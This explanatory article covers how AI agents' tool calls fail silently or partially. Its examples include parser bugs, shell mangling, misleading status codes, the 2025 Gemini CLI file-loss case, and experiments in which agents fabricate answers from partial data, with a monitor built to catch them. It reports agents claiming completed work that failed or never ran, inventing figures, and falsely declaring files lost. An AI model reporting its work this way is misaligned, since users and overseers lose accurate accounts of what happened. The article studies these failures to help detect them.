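# Partial and silent tool execution in AI agents: telling a wrong decision from a failed action

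## How a tool call can fail without the user being told

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns a tool result for the model to read. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. Some calls only fetch data. Others have side effects, which are lasting changes such as a payment or a moved file. Some of these changes are hard to undo, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the irreversible ones.

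When a tool call fails, the agent may receive an explicit error, such as "permission denied" (a signalled failure), or a result that looks like a success (a silent failure). In partial execution, only part of a call, or of a batch of calls, takes effect or returns data. After any of these, the agent's closing message can still report that everything went well. If the outcome later turns out badly, the user cannot tell whether the agent chose the wrong action or chose the right one but failed to complete it.

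In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's agent looks up the order, concludes that the shop owes the customer $48, and in a single reply requests a refund from the payment service, a note in the order record and an email to the customer. A minute later the customer reads, "I've refunded $48 to your card and sent you a confirmation." There is a lot of software between the agent's requests and that message.

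### Calls that never start

The model's reply is a stream of text, and a parser has to extract the tool calls from it. Models mark their calls in different ways, so a parser written for one model can misread another's output. Engineers at Red Hat describe parsers that expect one call per reply, so they keep the first and drop the rest. In the shop, only the first of the three calls would run, so the refund would go through but the order record would stay blank and no email would be sent. On the issue tracker of the web publishing system Drupal, contributor lpeabody reported the opposite bug, in which the software processed only the last of several requested calls. That bug would be worse for the shop, since the customer would get an email about a refund that never reached the payment service. Either bug may not raise an error, because the one call that ran succeeded.

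Parsers also lose single calls. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the open-source model-serving project vLLM, describes a test of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. vLLM at first successfully parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls. Most of the shortfall came from a badly assembled prompt, which led the model to write plain text where it should have called a tool. But the parser also discarded usable calls because their identifier read "search:2", without the expected prefix. Fixes to the prompt template raised the count to roughly a thousand.

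*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) documents a related fault in gateways, the proxies that route requests to several model providers. A model's reply arrives in fragments, each with an index that shows which tool call it belongs to. A gateway that handles each fragment in isolation can corrupt the index, so that pieces of two independent calls merge into one malformed call. The gateway still reports that the request succeeded.

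### Who can refuse

A call that is parsed successfully still needs permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions, based on building one harness and testing ten others. It distinguishes five sources of refusal within the harness: a person, a standing rule, the session's mode, the absence of anyone to ask, and a safety check. Outside the harness, the operating system can block access to a file, and the service can reject the request, for instance with a code meaning that the caller has not proved its identity.

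These refusals call for different responses. If a supervisor clicked "deny", they judged the refund to be a mistake, and the agent should drop it. If nobody was on duty to approve it, the refund may be proper, and the agent should ask again in the morning. If the operating system blocked the script, someone probably misconfigured the agent's account. But the model may receive only the word "denied", which Joshi warns can lead to retries and workarounds. The missing detail also undermines any later inquiry, because a supervisor's refusal is evidence about the agent's decision, while an operating system's refusal usually isn't.

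### Calls that change on the way

Suppose the call has permission and the refund tool is a small command-line script. The harness wraps the command in more text and hands it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell passes it through the operating system to the script, which parses it again. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into five hops, any of which can alter the call without notice. A typical alteration drops quotation marks, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which a message describing a code change contained backticks. The shell treated the words between them as a command and dropped them from the message.

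Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 shell calls that developers' agents had made on Windows. They selected the 11,982 whose text put them at risk of being changed, passed them through the same path without executing them, and found that 10.0% were altered. In 663 calls, the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had merged pairs of backslashes, and in 535 of those the wrong action ran with no reported error. The problem mainly affects Windows. On Linux, every command that a harness passed to its shell as a single argument arrived as written, and commands changed only where the harness reworked them or typed them in first.

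The harness also sets a time limit. Joshi ran a command with a three-second limit in his own harness, which reported a timeout, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. So a timeout on the refund means only that the caller stopped waiting, and the money may or may not have moved.

### Status codes and what they leave out

A tool call usually returns a code with its result, whether it succeeded or failed. A program gives its caller an exit code when it finishes, by convention 0 for success and any other number for failure. A web service returns a three-digit HTTP status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and those in the 500s indicate a problem at the server. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry* is the official list and includes 429 (Too Many Requests), 503 (Service Unavailable) and 504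 (Gateway Timeout).

The status code belongs to the response envelope, the part that reports status, which can indicate success even when the content, the data itself, contains an error. AWS's *CopyObject*, the reference page for copying files within Amazon's cloud storage, warns that a "200 OK" response can contain either a success or an error. The caller gets an ordinary error if the fault occurs before the copy starts, but if it occurs during the copy, the service puts the error in the body of the 200 response. A harness that checks only the code will then report a success to the model.

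A refund can fail after an agent has reported it as complete, even if no software malfunctions, because a payment service can accept a refund request long before the refund is complete. *The Refund object*, a reference page from the large payments company Stripe, lists five possible statuses for a refund: pending, requires_action, succeeded, failed and canceled. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) gives three reasons for the pending status. The refund may still be processing, the original charge may not have settled, or the merchant's balance may be too low to cover the refund. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a card refund stays pending when the balance is too low and fails if the balance is still too low after 45 days. The merchant then has to pay the customer some other way. In that case, an agent that treats acceptance as completion would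 tell the user the refund was complete about six weeks before it failed.

Status codes are also imprecise. Joshi points out that a model provider may use the same code for a momentary overload, a short rate limit and an exhausted usage allowance. The right wait before retrying is a few seconds for an overload, about a minute for a rate limit, and until the provider's stated reset time for an exhausted allowance.

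An envelope also doesn't necessarily show that its content is incomplete. If the shop's lookup tool returns only the first 20 of a customer's 31 orders, the result is still a list with a success code. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail on purpose to study how agents respond. In one example they give, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

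When a tool call has visibly failed, the agent needs to know whether trying again could help. A transient fault may clear by itself, while a persistent one will recur until something else changes. In Kaynar and colleagues' setup, timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, with a 50% chance of success on each retry. Denied permissions, missing credentials, missing files, malformed output, partial data and non-zero exit codes are persistent. Under those settings, a transient fault has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of surviving three retries. If both kinds of fault were equally likely at first, a persistent fault is eight times as likely as a transient one after three failed retries. Retrying doesn't expose a cut-off list, however, because the second read is cut off too. Real faults also don't always fit neatly into these two categories. The shop's low balance, for example,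 will persist however many times the agent retries, but will clear as soon as someone tops up the account.

### Wrong decision or failed action

Information can also be lost at the final stage, when the model writes its closing message from whatever its context contains. The message may report a pending refund as "refunded", or describe work for which the model made no tool call. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bugs caused by the interaction between model and harness in four agent projects, and 108 of them were silent. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex described starting a program, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request. Codex had no permission to use those tools, and the harness's log contained none of the calls.

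When a refund goes wrong, we need to establish separately whether the decision was sound, given what the agent was shown, and whether the action took effect, because either can be true without the other.

| | The action took effect as requested | The action failed, stopped partway or changed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision, given what the agent was shown** | The record shows a broken kettle and no earlier refund. The customer receives $48. | The record is the same, but the refund stays pending for lack of funds and fails after 45 days. |
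| **Unsound decision, given what the agent was shown** | The record shows that the shop refunded the kettle last week. The agent refunds it again, and the customer receives a second $48. | The record shows last week's refund, and the agent requests another. The parser drops the call, and no money moves. |

The agent could send the message "I've refunded $48 to your card and sent you a confirmation" in every cell. In the bottom right cell, the customer might even believe it because they received $48 the week before, and nobody would learn that the agent had tried to pay twice.

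Cases in the top right cell are common in practice. Yang and colleagues had 13 models save a code change under a message containing quotation marks, on a Windows path that mangles them. All 13 wrote a correct command. The intended message was in place after only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent claimed completion anyway.

Whether a decision is sound depends on what the agent was shown. If the order history was cut off just before the line recording last week's refund, the agent's second refund is a sound decision, properly executed, with a bad result, and the fault lies in the earlier lookup. The table therefore has to be applied to each call separately. It also applies to the closing message. An agent that read "pending" and wrote "refunded" made a sound decision about the refund but an unsound one about what to report.

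People and models both find it hard to tell a wrong decision from a failed action. Yang and colleagues studied 102 failed shell calls for which two human annotators had agreed on the cause, though execution evidence overrode the label in a few cases. The execution path had caused 56 of the failures. A language model that judged the same failures from the agent's transcript blamed the agent's model for 97 of them. The sample was not built to show how common path failures are, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now an old model. A better judge would still lack evidence, because the transcript doesn't record what the shell received. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs, and in 168 of them users proposed changes to the harness or complained about it. Developers attributed 39 of the 255 to the model, and in 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the fix belonged.

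Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file between two computers. Even if the network checks every packet, the file can still be damaged on a disk or in memory. The program should therefore read the finished copy back from the destination disk and compare its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with the original's. Saltzer and colleagues argue that success can be defined only at the application level, so the decisive check must happen there, and lower-level checks merely reduce the number of retries. A delivery receipt is also insufficient, because it shows that a message arrived, not that the receiving program acted on it. For the shop, the equivalent check is a read-back, a query to the payment service after the refund call asking for the refund's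 current status. This works less well than it does for files, because the status may stay "pending" for weeks, and starting over after a failed check, as the paper suggests, is harmless when copying a file but may pay a customer twice.

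## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI had destroyed his files while moving them to a new folder. He later found the files elsewhere on his disk, so it seems that the agent misplaced them and then told him they were gone. News sites repeated a different account, probably wrong, in which the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before.

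### The session

Gupta works for the cybersecurity firm Cyware and isn't a developer. In Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a report by the news site Mashable, he calls himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", which means describing what you want and leaving the programming to an agent. He had been trying out Claude Code and kept the results in a test folder. Users of the programming forum Hacker News quoted his instruction, the agent's commands and its replies in a discussion, a copy of which is hosted on a site called frontpage. Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was in to "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project".

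The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and decided to create a new folder and move the files there. It first ran the Windows command `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the folder one level up (`..`), which should have been the desktop. Next it ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. When the agent checked the original folder, the files were gone but the subfolders were still there, because the asterisk doesn't cover subfolders. It then moved those separately.

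Gupta found no new folder on his desktop. He asked the agent to undo the move, and it searched for the files but couldn't find them. In its last message it wrote, "I have lost your data." It said that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that its moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty.

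### How a move can erase files

The Windows `move` command can both move and rename files, depending on whether the destination is an existing folder. Suppose someone moves budget.xlsx, notes.txt and plan.docx to `..\archive` one at a time, in that order. If nothing called "archive" exists, Windows treats the word as a new name for the file. Unless something prevents overwriting, each later move replaces the previous file, so only the contents of plan.docx remain, in a file named "archive".

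| Command | If the folder `archive` exists | If it doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| `move budget.xlsx ..\archive` | The folder contains budget.xlsx. | The budget becomes a file called `archive`. |
| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | The folder contains budget.xlsx and notes.txt. | The notes become `archive`, and the budget is gone. |
| `move plan.docx ..\archive` | The folder contains all three files. | The plan becomes `archive`, and the notes are gone too. |

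All three commands succeed in both columns, so an agent that only checks for errors would see nothing wrong. A backslash at the end of the destination (`..\archive\`) removes the ambiguity. When one Hacker News commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it couldn't find the path and moved nothing. The Linux command `mv` also renames a single file if the destination doesn't exist. Another commenter said that Windows has a separate rename command dating from the first version of DOS, its predecessor, and that `move` could also rename files when Microsoft added it years later.

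Gupta blamed this mechanism for his loss in his write-up, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeated the explanation, as did *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms.

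### Why overwriting is unlikely

`move` normally prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file. The commenter layer8 noted that it doesn't when run from a batch file (a saved list of commands), and an agent's commands might run that way. But the agent had used an asterisk to move all the files with one command. layer8 and another commenter, Ukv, wrote that Windows rejects such a command if the destination isn't a folder, with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third, llm_nerd, maintained that Windows creates the missing folder instead. Either way, no files would be lost. The overwriting could have happened only if something had split the command into a separate move for each file. One commenter raised that possibility, but offered no evidence that Gemini CLI works that way.

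Overwriting would also have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project". The commenter clippyplz pointed out that the session's output showed no such file on the desktop. It wasn't in the original folder either, if the agent was right that the folder was empty.

Gupta then withdrew the central claim. According to the commenter suttontom, Gupta wrote in the bug report he had filed, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search," meaning the top level of the computer's main disk. Gupta apologised for the alarm but thought the bug was still valid from a user's point of view, though much less severe. The quotation is second-hand, but it is specific, goes against what Gupta had argued in public, and would explain why nobody saw the leftover file.

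The correction did not spread widely. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database still stated that the moves had overwritten all but one file. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) likewise describes the data loss as irreversible. That AI-generated entry also mentions urgent patches from Google. But it combines Gupta's case with a separate security flaw that exposed users to data theft, so the patches are not evidence that Google responded to Gupta. Mashable asked Google for comment and had received none when it published.

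### Where the files went

The main evidence that `mkdir` failed was that the new folder wasn't on the desktop. But the desktop would have looked the same if Windows had created the folder somewhere else. Ukv argued that it had, because `mkdir` had produced no error and the agent had apparently been able to move files to the same location. Ukv guessed that Gemini CLI reached the project through a link stored elsewhere on the disk. The asterisk would then pick up the right files, while the two dots would lead to the folder above the link. Ukv wrongly expected the files to be in Gemini's own program folder, but a link one level below C:\ would have had the effect that Gupta described. No one in the discussion confirmed this, and `mkdir` may have failed, with the files reaching C:\ some other way.

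Commands do sometimes run in the wrong folder without an error. The agent in the code editor Cursor can specify the folder for a command. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, a user called reiz_fizz reported that when several projects were open, the editor ignored this setting and ran the command in the first project. The files went into the wrong project, but the tool result showed the folder the agent had requested. The user discovered this with `pwd`, which prints the current folder. Cursor confirmed the bug and acknowledged that the agent couldn't detect it because the result was misleading. An agent's files can therefore end up in the wrong folder even when the agent specifies the right one, though this doesn't show that Gemini CLI had the same fault.

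### What the agent's explanation was worth

The agent based its explanation on a "review of the commands", meaning that it reread the session. It could see that the files weren't where it expected, and a failed `mkdir` could explain that. It had no separate record of what Windows had done, so it was right to say "likely". That word disappeared as the story spread, and WinBuzzer stated as fact that the folder "was never created".

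The claim that files were overwritten came from Gupta's write-up, not from the agent's message. In the write-up, Gupta said that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had prepared the technical analysis with the help of AI. He cited Microsoft's documentation for the behaviour of `move`, but several commenters followed the link and couldn't find that behaviour there. He later wrote that the agent's replies, and the subsequent "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole".

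The commenter chowells argued that it isn't worth asking an agent why something went wrong, because a model can't inspect its own reasons and will only write what a person might say in its place. Another commenter, gpm, replied that a model can at least reread its context faster than a person can, and that the context sometimes includes material the interface hides from the user. The model might notice, for example, that the harness had cut off a command's output. That seems right when the context contains the answer, but a model may respond just as fluently when it doesn't. The commenter nullc suggested testing this by inventing a transcript and asking the model why it did the things described there. In nullc's experience, the model makes up a reason. If Gupta's files ended up in the wrong place because `..` pointed to the wrong directory, the agent could not have found out which directory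 that was by rereading `..\anuraag_xyz project`.

The tone of the message probably made it more convincing. The agent accused itself of "gross incompetence" and called the failure "irreversible". We tend to believe people who confess to something that serious because a false confession would do them great harm, but a model loses nothing by apologizing. In the same discussion, users quoted similar language from Gemini 2.5 Pro during ordinary debugging, including an apology for "another inexcusable error".

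The failed search was also weak evidence that the files were gone. According to the Gemini CLI documentation, the agent's file tools work only inside a root folder, usually the one where the user launched the program. The agent's `move` command had taken the files out of that folder, so its file tools couldn't search their new location.

### Decision, execution and the missing check

If `mkdir` returned no error, as Ukv understood the session, the move belongs under "sound decision, failed action" in the earlier table of decisions and executions, because creating a folder and then filling it is a reasonable plan. If `mkdir` did return an error and the agent ignored it, going ahead with the move was a bad decision.

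The choice of location is more debatable. Gupta's instruction didn't specify where the new folder should go. WinBuzzer took him to mean a subfolder of the existing one, but the agent chose a location one level up. A subfolder would have avoided the two dots, and the agent's file tools could have listed its contents.

The agent made a separate, unsound decision when it told Gupta that his data was lost. Its only evidence was that it couldn't find the files in the places it could search. If Gupta had believed this, he might never have looked in C:\.

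WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, identified the lack of a read-back after `mkdir` as the main technical failure. Whether a read-back would have helped depends on what went wrong and how the agent referred to the folder when it checked.

| Check | If `mkdir` failed | If `mkdir` created the folder in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exit code of `mkdir` | A non-zero code would stop the agent before it moved anything. | The code would be 0, and the agent would carry on. |
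| Refuse to overwrite files | At most one file would lose its name, and none would lose its contents. | This would make no difference. |
| List `..\anuraag_xyz project` from the same shell | The folder would be missing. | The folder would appear, and all would seem well. |
| List the folder by its full path on the desktop | The folder would be missing. | The folder would be missing. |

Only the last check catches both faults, because it doesn't depend on `..`. It would have stopped the agent before the first move, but it wouldn't have shown which fault had occurred. To find out, the agent could have resolved `..\anuraag_xyz project` to a full path and checked whether the folder existed there. If it did, `mkdir` had created it in the wrong place. If it didn't, `mkdir` had failed.

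OpenAI has since added a similar precaution to Codex. In guidance adopted in March 2026, iceweasel-oai (2026) tells the agent to work out the full destination path before any recursive move or deletion on Windows (one that includes subfolders), and to check that this path is inside the intended workspace or a folder the user has named. The agent should also use a single shell throughout, rather than list paths in one shell and pass them to another for moving or deletion.

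## Denied permissions and partial data: the RetryRealistic experiments

Nobody has established what Windows did with Gupta's files, because the only evidence is a transcript and some informed guesses. Researchers can avoid this problem by making a tool fail on purpose. They then know which call failed, how it failed and what the right answer was, so they can check the agent's final message against these facts. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment, RetryRealistic, for such experiments. They found that agents usually admitted failure when they were denied access to a file, but often gave a confident wrong answer when a tool returned only part of the data.

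### The test environment

Agents in RetryRealistic work on real files, and the operating system enforces the permissions. They also query SQLite databases, send requests to a web server on the same machine, and run commands in a restricted shell. They have eight tools and 30 multi-step tasks.

Kaynar and colleagues injected nine types of fault. Three, including timeouts, are transient. The other six, including denied permissions and partial data, are persistent, so the agent has to find another source or report that it couldn't finish. Not every fault suits every task. Partial data appeared in 27 tasks, for example, and denied permissions in 24. Four agents attempted each of the 175 pairs of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 runs.

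In each run, the agent either gave the correct answer, reported that it could not get the data (an honest failure), or fabricated an answer. Fabrication in this study means any wrong answer that the agent states as fact, even one it calculated from data a tool returned.

### The four agents

Two of the four agents run on old models from Meta's Llama family. One is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024, and Meta released its last Llama models in April 2025. The third agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, an October 2025 model that Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* ranks 109th of 240 models. The fourth runs on DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview in two sizes in April 2026, and the study doesn't specify which size it used.

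The two Llama agents answered correctly in 19% and 33% of runs, and DeepSeek in 68%. The average across all four agents was 45.6%, which implies about 63% for Haiku. Of all runs, 37.1% ended in honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication. Fabrication rates ranged from 6% for DeepSeek to 26% for the worst agent.

None of these models is at the frontier in late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the best current agents would fail. But newer agents also report confidently on data they haven't fully read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that frontier agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In that study the agents themselves skipped the files, whereas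 in RetryRealistic a tool withheld the data.

### What agents did after a refusal

When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents honestly reported the failure in 225 of 288 runs (78.1%). They fabricated an answer in 15% and reached the correct answer in about 7%.

The high rate of honest failure partly reflects how hard this fault is to overcome. If the system blocks the only file that contains the answer, the best the agent can do is say so. In an arm where agents could change file permissions, only DeepSeek did substantially better.

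These failures are at least easy to diagnose. The agent reports in its closing message that it couldn't read the file, and the system's error confirms this. Whoever reads the message can then find out whether the permission was missing by mistake or on purpose. In the 15% of runs that ended in fabrication, the closing message omits the refusal, but the transcript still contains it. Anyone who checks the transcript will see that the agent received an error and gave an answer anyway, which is an unsound decision about what to report.

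### What agents did with part of the data

Partial data led to fabrication in 124 of 324 runs (38.3%), the highest rate for any fault. In the earlier sales example, the agent reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. The missing half of the rows contained the other $16,750, about a third of the total.

The agent's arithmetic was correct. Even if it had known that half the rows were missing, it couldn't have worked out the total from the rows it had, because doubling its figure would have given the wrong answer, $64,000. A separate query for the table's row count would have exposed the gap, unless the fault affected that query too.

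It's debatable whether "fabrication" is the right word for this. An agent that is refused access to a sales table and reports revenue of $45,000 has made the number up, whereas the agent that reported $32,000 had tool results to support the whole figure. If fabrication means asserting a value that the tools didn't support, only the first agent fabricated. The broader definition is reasonable for measuring whether the user ends up with a false figure, but it doesn't show whether the agent did anything wrong. The problem is worse for web responses, where the "partial" fault changes the scale of the numbers instead of removing some of them. A page that should show a price of $20 might show $10, and an agent that accurately repeated this would count as a fabricator.

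On the other hand, 38.3% is too low an estimate of the danger when missing data affects the result, because 84 of the 307 partial-data faults that fired did not alter the data. If none of those 84 runs ended in fabrication, the rate among the other runs could be as high as 56%. The real rate is probably somewhat lower, since weak agents also get things wrong when their data is intact.

DeepSeek, the most capable of the four agents, fabricated answers in 22 of its 81 partial-data runs (27.2%), compared with 42% for the other three agents combined. Only 15% of DeepSeek's runs involved partial data, but they accounted for about two thirds of its fabrications. So DeepSeek mostly avoided making up answers after a visible error, and its fabrications came largely from data that looked complete.

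Agents also receive incomplete data in deployment. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a deployed agent whose harness had cut short 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model. Every cut left broken JSON, a text format in which each opening bracket needs a closing one, so the model could in principle see that something was missing. In a controlled experiment, the first effect of such cuts was 43% more tool calls, not wrong answers.

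Models may be more likely to handle partial data honestly when the break is visible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with results that ended before the value the user had asked for. The model gave a dishonest answer in only 3.5% of those cases. Half a sales table is harder to recognise as incomplete, because the remaining rows can still be added up.

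### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that when an agent states a wrong answer after a tool fault, it does so because it never noticed the fault. They call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and then builds its answer on that data. The other obvious explanation is that the agent retries, fails again, fills its context with confusing error messages and finally invents something to finish the task.

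Their first piece of evidence is the relation between retries and outcomes in 1,535 runs.

| Retries of the failed call | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

Fabrication falls as the number of retries rises, but it should increase if repeated failure drove agents to invent answers. This is good evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence for silent ingestion, because the study never counts faults without an error message as retries, which puts the partial-data runs in the top row whatever the agent did. Without them, the fabrication rate in that row would be roughly 15%.

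The bottom row has a different problem, because runs with three or more retries mostly involve persistent faults, for which honest failure is often the best possible result. We therefore can't conclude from the table that making agents retry more would make them more honest.

The experiments also don't settle whether it helps to repeat a call that returned partial data. Agents did so in only 55 of 609 runs, which Kaynar and colleagues consider too few to judge. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of agents that use real web services, gives little reason to expect retrying to help. In 94 runs that ended on an empty result, agents tried a different search value 11 times and never recovered any data. One agent dropped the search filter and received more than 42 million rows.

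### Changing only the returned content

A better test of silent ingestion changes only what the tool returns. In 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and for the same length of time. The agent received misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
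|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often with partial data as with a denial. Only the content differed, so it must have caused the gap. An empty result also arrives without an error, yet agents fabricated only slightly more often with one than after a denial, so the missing error message alone can't explain the high rate for partial data. Agents fabricated mainly when they had plausible rows to work with.

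The rate of honest failure hardly changed across the three conditions, but a denial raised the share of correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because agents that knew the data was unavailable looked for it elsewhere. In the runs with denied file permissions, by contrast, there was seldom another way to get the answer. A clear refusal can therefore help the agent finish the task, as well as help the user understand why when it doesn't.

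The size of the effect depends on the model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, which fits silent ingestion very well. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial, so it often made up an answer even when the tool had reported that the data was unavailable. Undetected faults can therefore explain only a small part of that model's fabrications.

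Search tools show a similar pattern. They normally return the closest matches even when no document contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, replaced those irrelevant matches with a one-sentence refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 57% of unanswerable questions, up from 28%. The rate rose by only 2 percentage points for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, because they answered from memory instead. Models couldn't do that with a shop's sales table, because none has memorised it.

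### How much the type of fault explains

On average, the type of fault affects how agents fail more than the model does. Kaynar and colleagues write that it "governs" how agents fail, which is a strong word because fault type and model each explain only a small share of the variance. Knowing either one only slightly improves a prediction of how a single run will end. Most runs with partial data did not end in fabrication, and some runs with a plain refusal did. The rest of the variation must come from other things, such as the task, chance, and whether the missing rows mattered to the answer.

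The same caution applies to inferring the cause of a bad answer. The agents fabricated answers in about 363 of the 2,100 runs, and partial data was the fault in 124 of those. Although partial data was the most dangerous fault, anyone who blamed it for a fabricated answer would have been wrong about two times in three. Finding the cause requires a record of what the tool returned and what it should have returned, which the researchers had because they injected the faults themselves.

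### A monitor for the agent's work

Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor, a separate system that watches the agent and checks its answer. Once an error appears, a language model reviews each later step. It reads the task, the transcript so far, and the numbers of retries and consecutive errors. It looks for five mistakes: repeating a call that keeps failing in the same way, drifting to a different question, stating facts that no tool returned, giving up after one error, and misreading the error. If it finds one, it sends the agent a correction, up to five times per run. The reviewing model's instructions recommend a different response for each kind of fault.

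| Fault | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Timeout, unavailable service or locked database | Retry once or twice, then switch to another source or report the failure. |
| Denied permission or missing credentials | Don't retry. Use another source or report that the data is unavailable. |
| Missing file | List the folder to find the right name, and don't invent the contents. |
| Malformed or partial data | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable. |

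When the agent is about to submit its answer, the Monitor runs four checks on it. The first three use ordinary code and the structured results that the tools returned. One looks for values in the answer that appear in no tool result, which would catch an agent that was denied the sales table and reported $45,000 anyway. Another repeats a sum or similar operation on the rows the agent retrieved and compares the results. The fourth check uses a language model to decide whether the agent has answered a different question, such as by giving April's revenue when the user asked for March's. The model's instructions forbid it to reject an honest report that data was unavailable.

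An answer that fails a check goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent may revise it once. The Monitor doesn't block anything, so the agent can keep a correct answer despite a mistaken objection. In tasks that asked for a derived value, such as a total converted into another unit, the recalculation sometimes compared the answer with the wrong figure and rejected a correct result.

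| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| The three code checks | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |
| All four checks | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |

With all four checks, fabrication fell for every agent. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55% for the two Llama agents, and from 67.6% to 73.9% for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often but was also correct 5.7 points less often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the agent is used. For example, a shop that acts on its agent's sales figures may prefer fewer answers if a larger share of them are true.

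Some of the gain may come from the strong proprietary model that the Monitor uses rather than from checking itself. The weakest agents, which had the most to learn from that model, improved most. With the code checks alone, DeepSeek's share of correct answers fell slightly, to 66.3%. Kaynar and colleagues think their results understate what the Monitor could do, because it wrongly rejected some correct answers.

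### Why the monitor misses partial data

The full Monitor reduced fabrication from about 13% of runs to 7% across the other eight faults combined. With partial data, it prevented only about one fabrication in six, and the code checks alone didn't help.

One reason is that the Monitor starts only after an error, and partial data doesn't produce one. Its instructions include sensible advice for partial data, which is to retry once and then treat the data as unavailable. But in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the Monitor never acted, so the agent never received this advice.

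The sales example shows that starting earlier would not be enough, because all these checks compare the answer with the tool result, and in that example the tool result is wrong. All the agent's figures came from a tool, so a search for unsupported values would find nothing. The rows it received add up to $32,000, so the recalculation would match its answer. The user asked for total revenue and the agent gave a figure for it, so the language model would not flag a change of question.

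More capable models don't solve this problem. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return a first page or a capped list without indicating what they left out, and argues that no model can tell whether a result is complete when the tool leaves that information out. If the sales tool had returned 50 rows and a note that the table contained 100, one line of code could have caught the error, and the harness could have stopped the agent from presenting the sum of those rows as the total.

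### Removing the reasoning and asking for honesty

Kaynar and colleagues also tested two simpler changes to the agents. In one, they removed the chain of thought, the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. In the other, they added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned.

| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated with partial data |
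|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38% |
| No chain of thought | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% | 52% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 40% |

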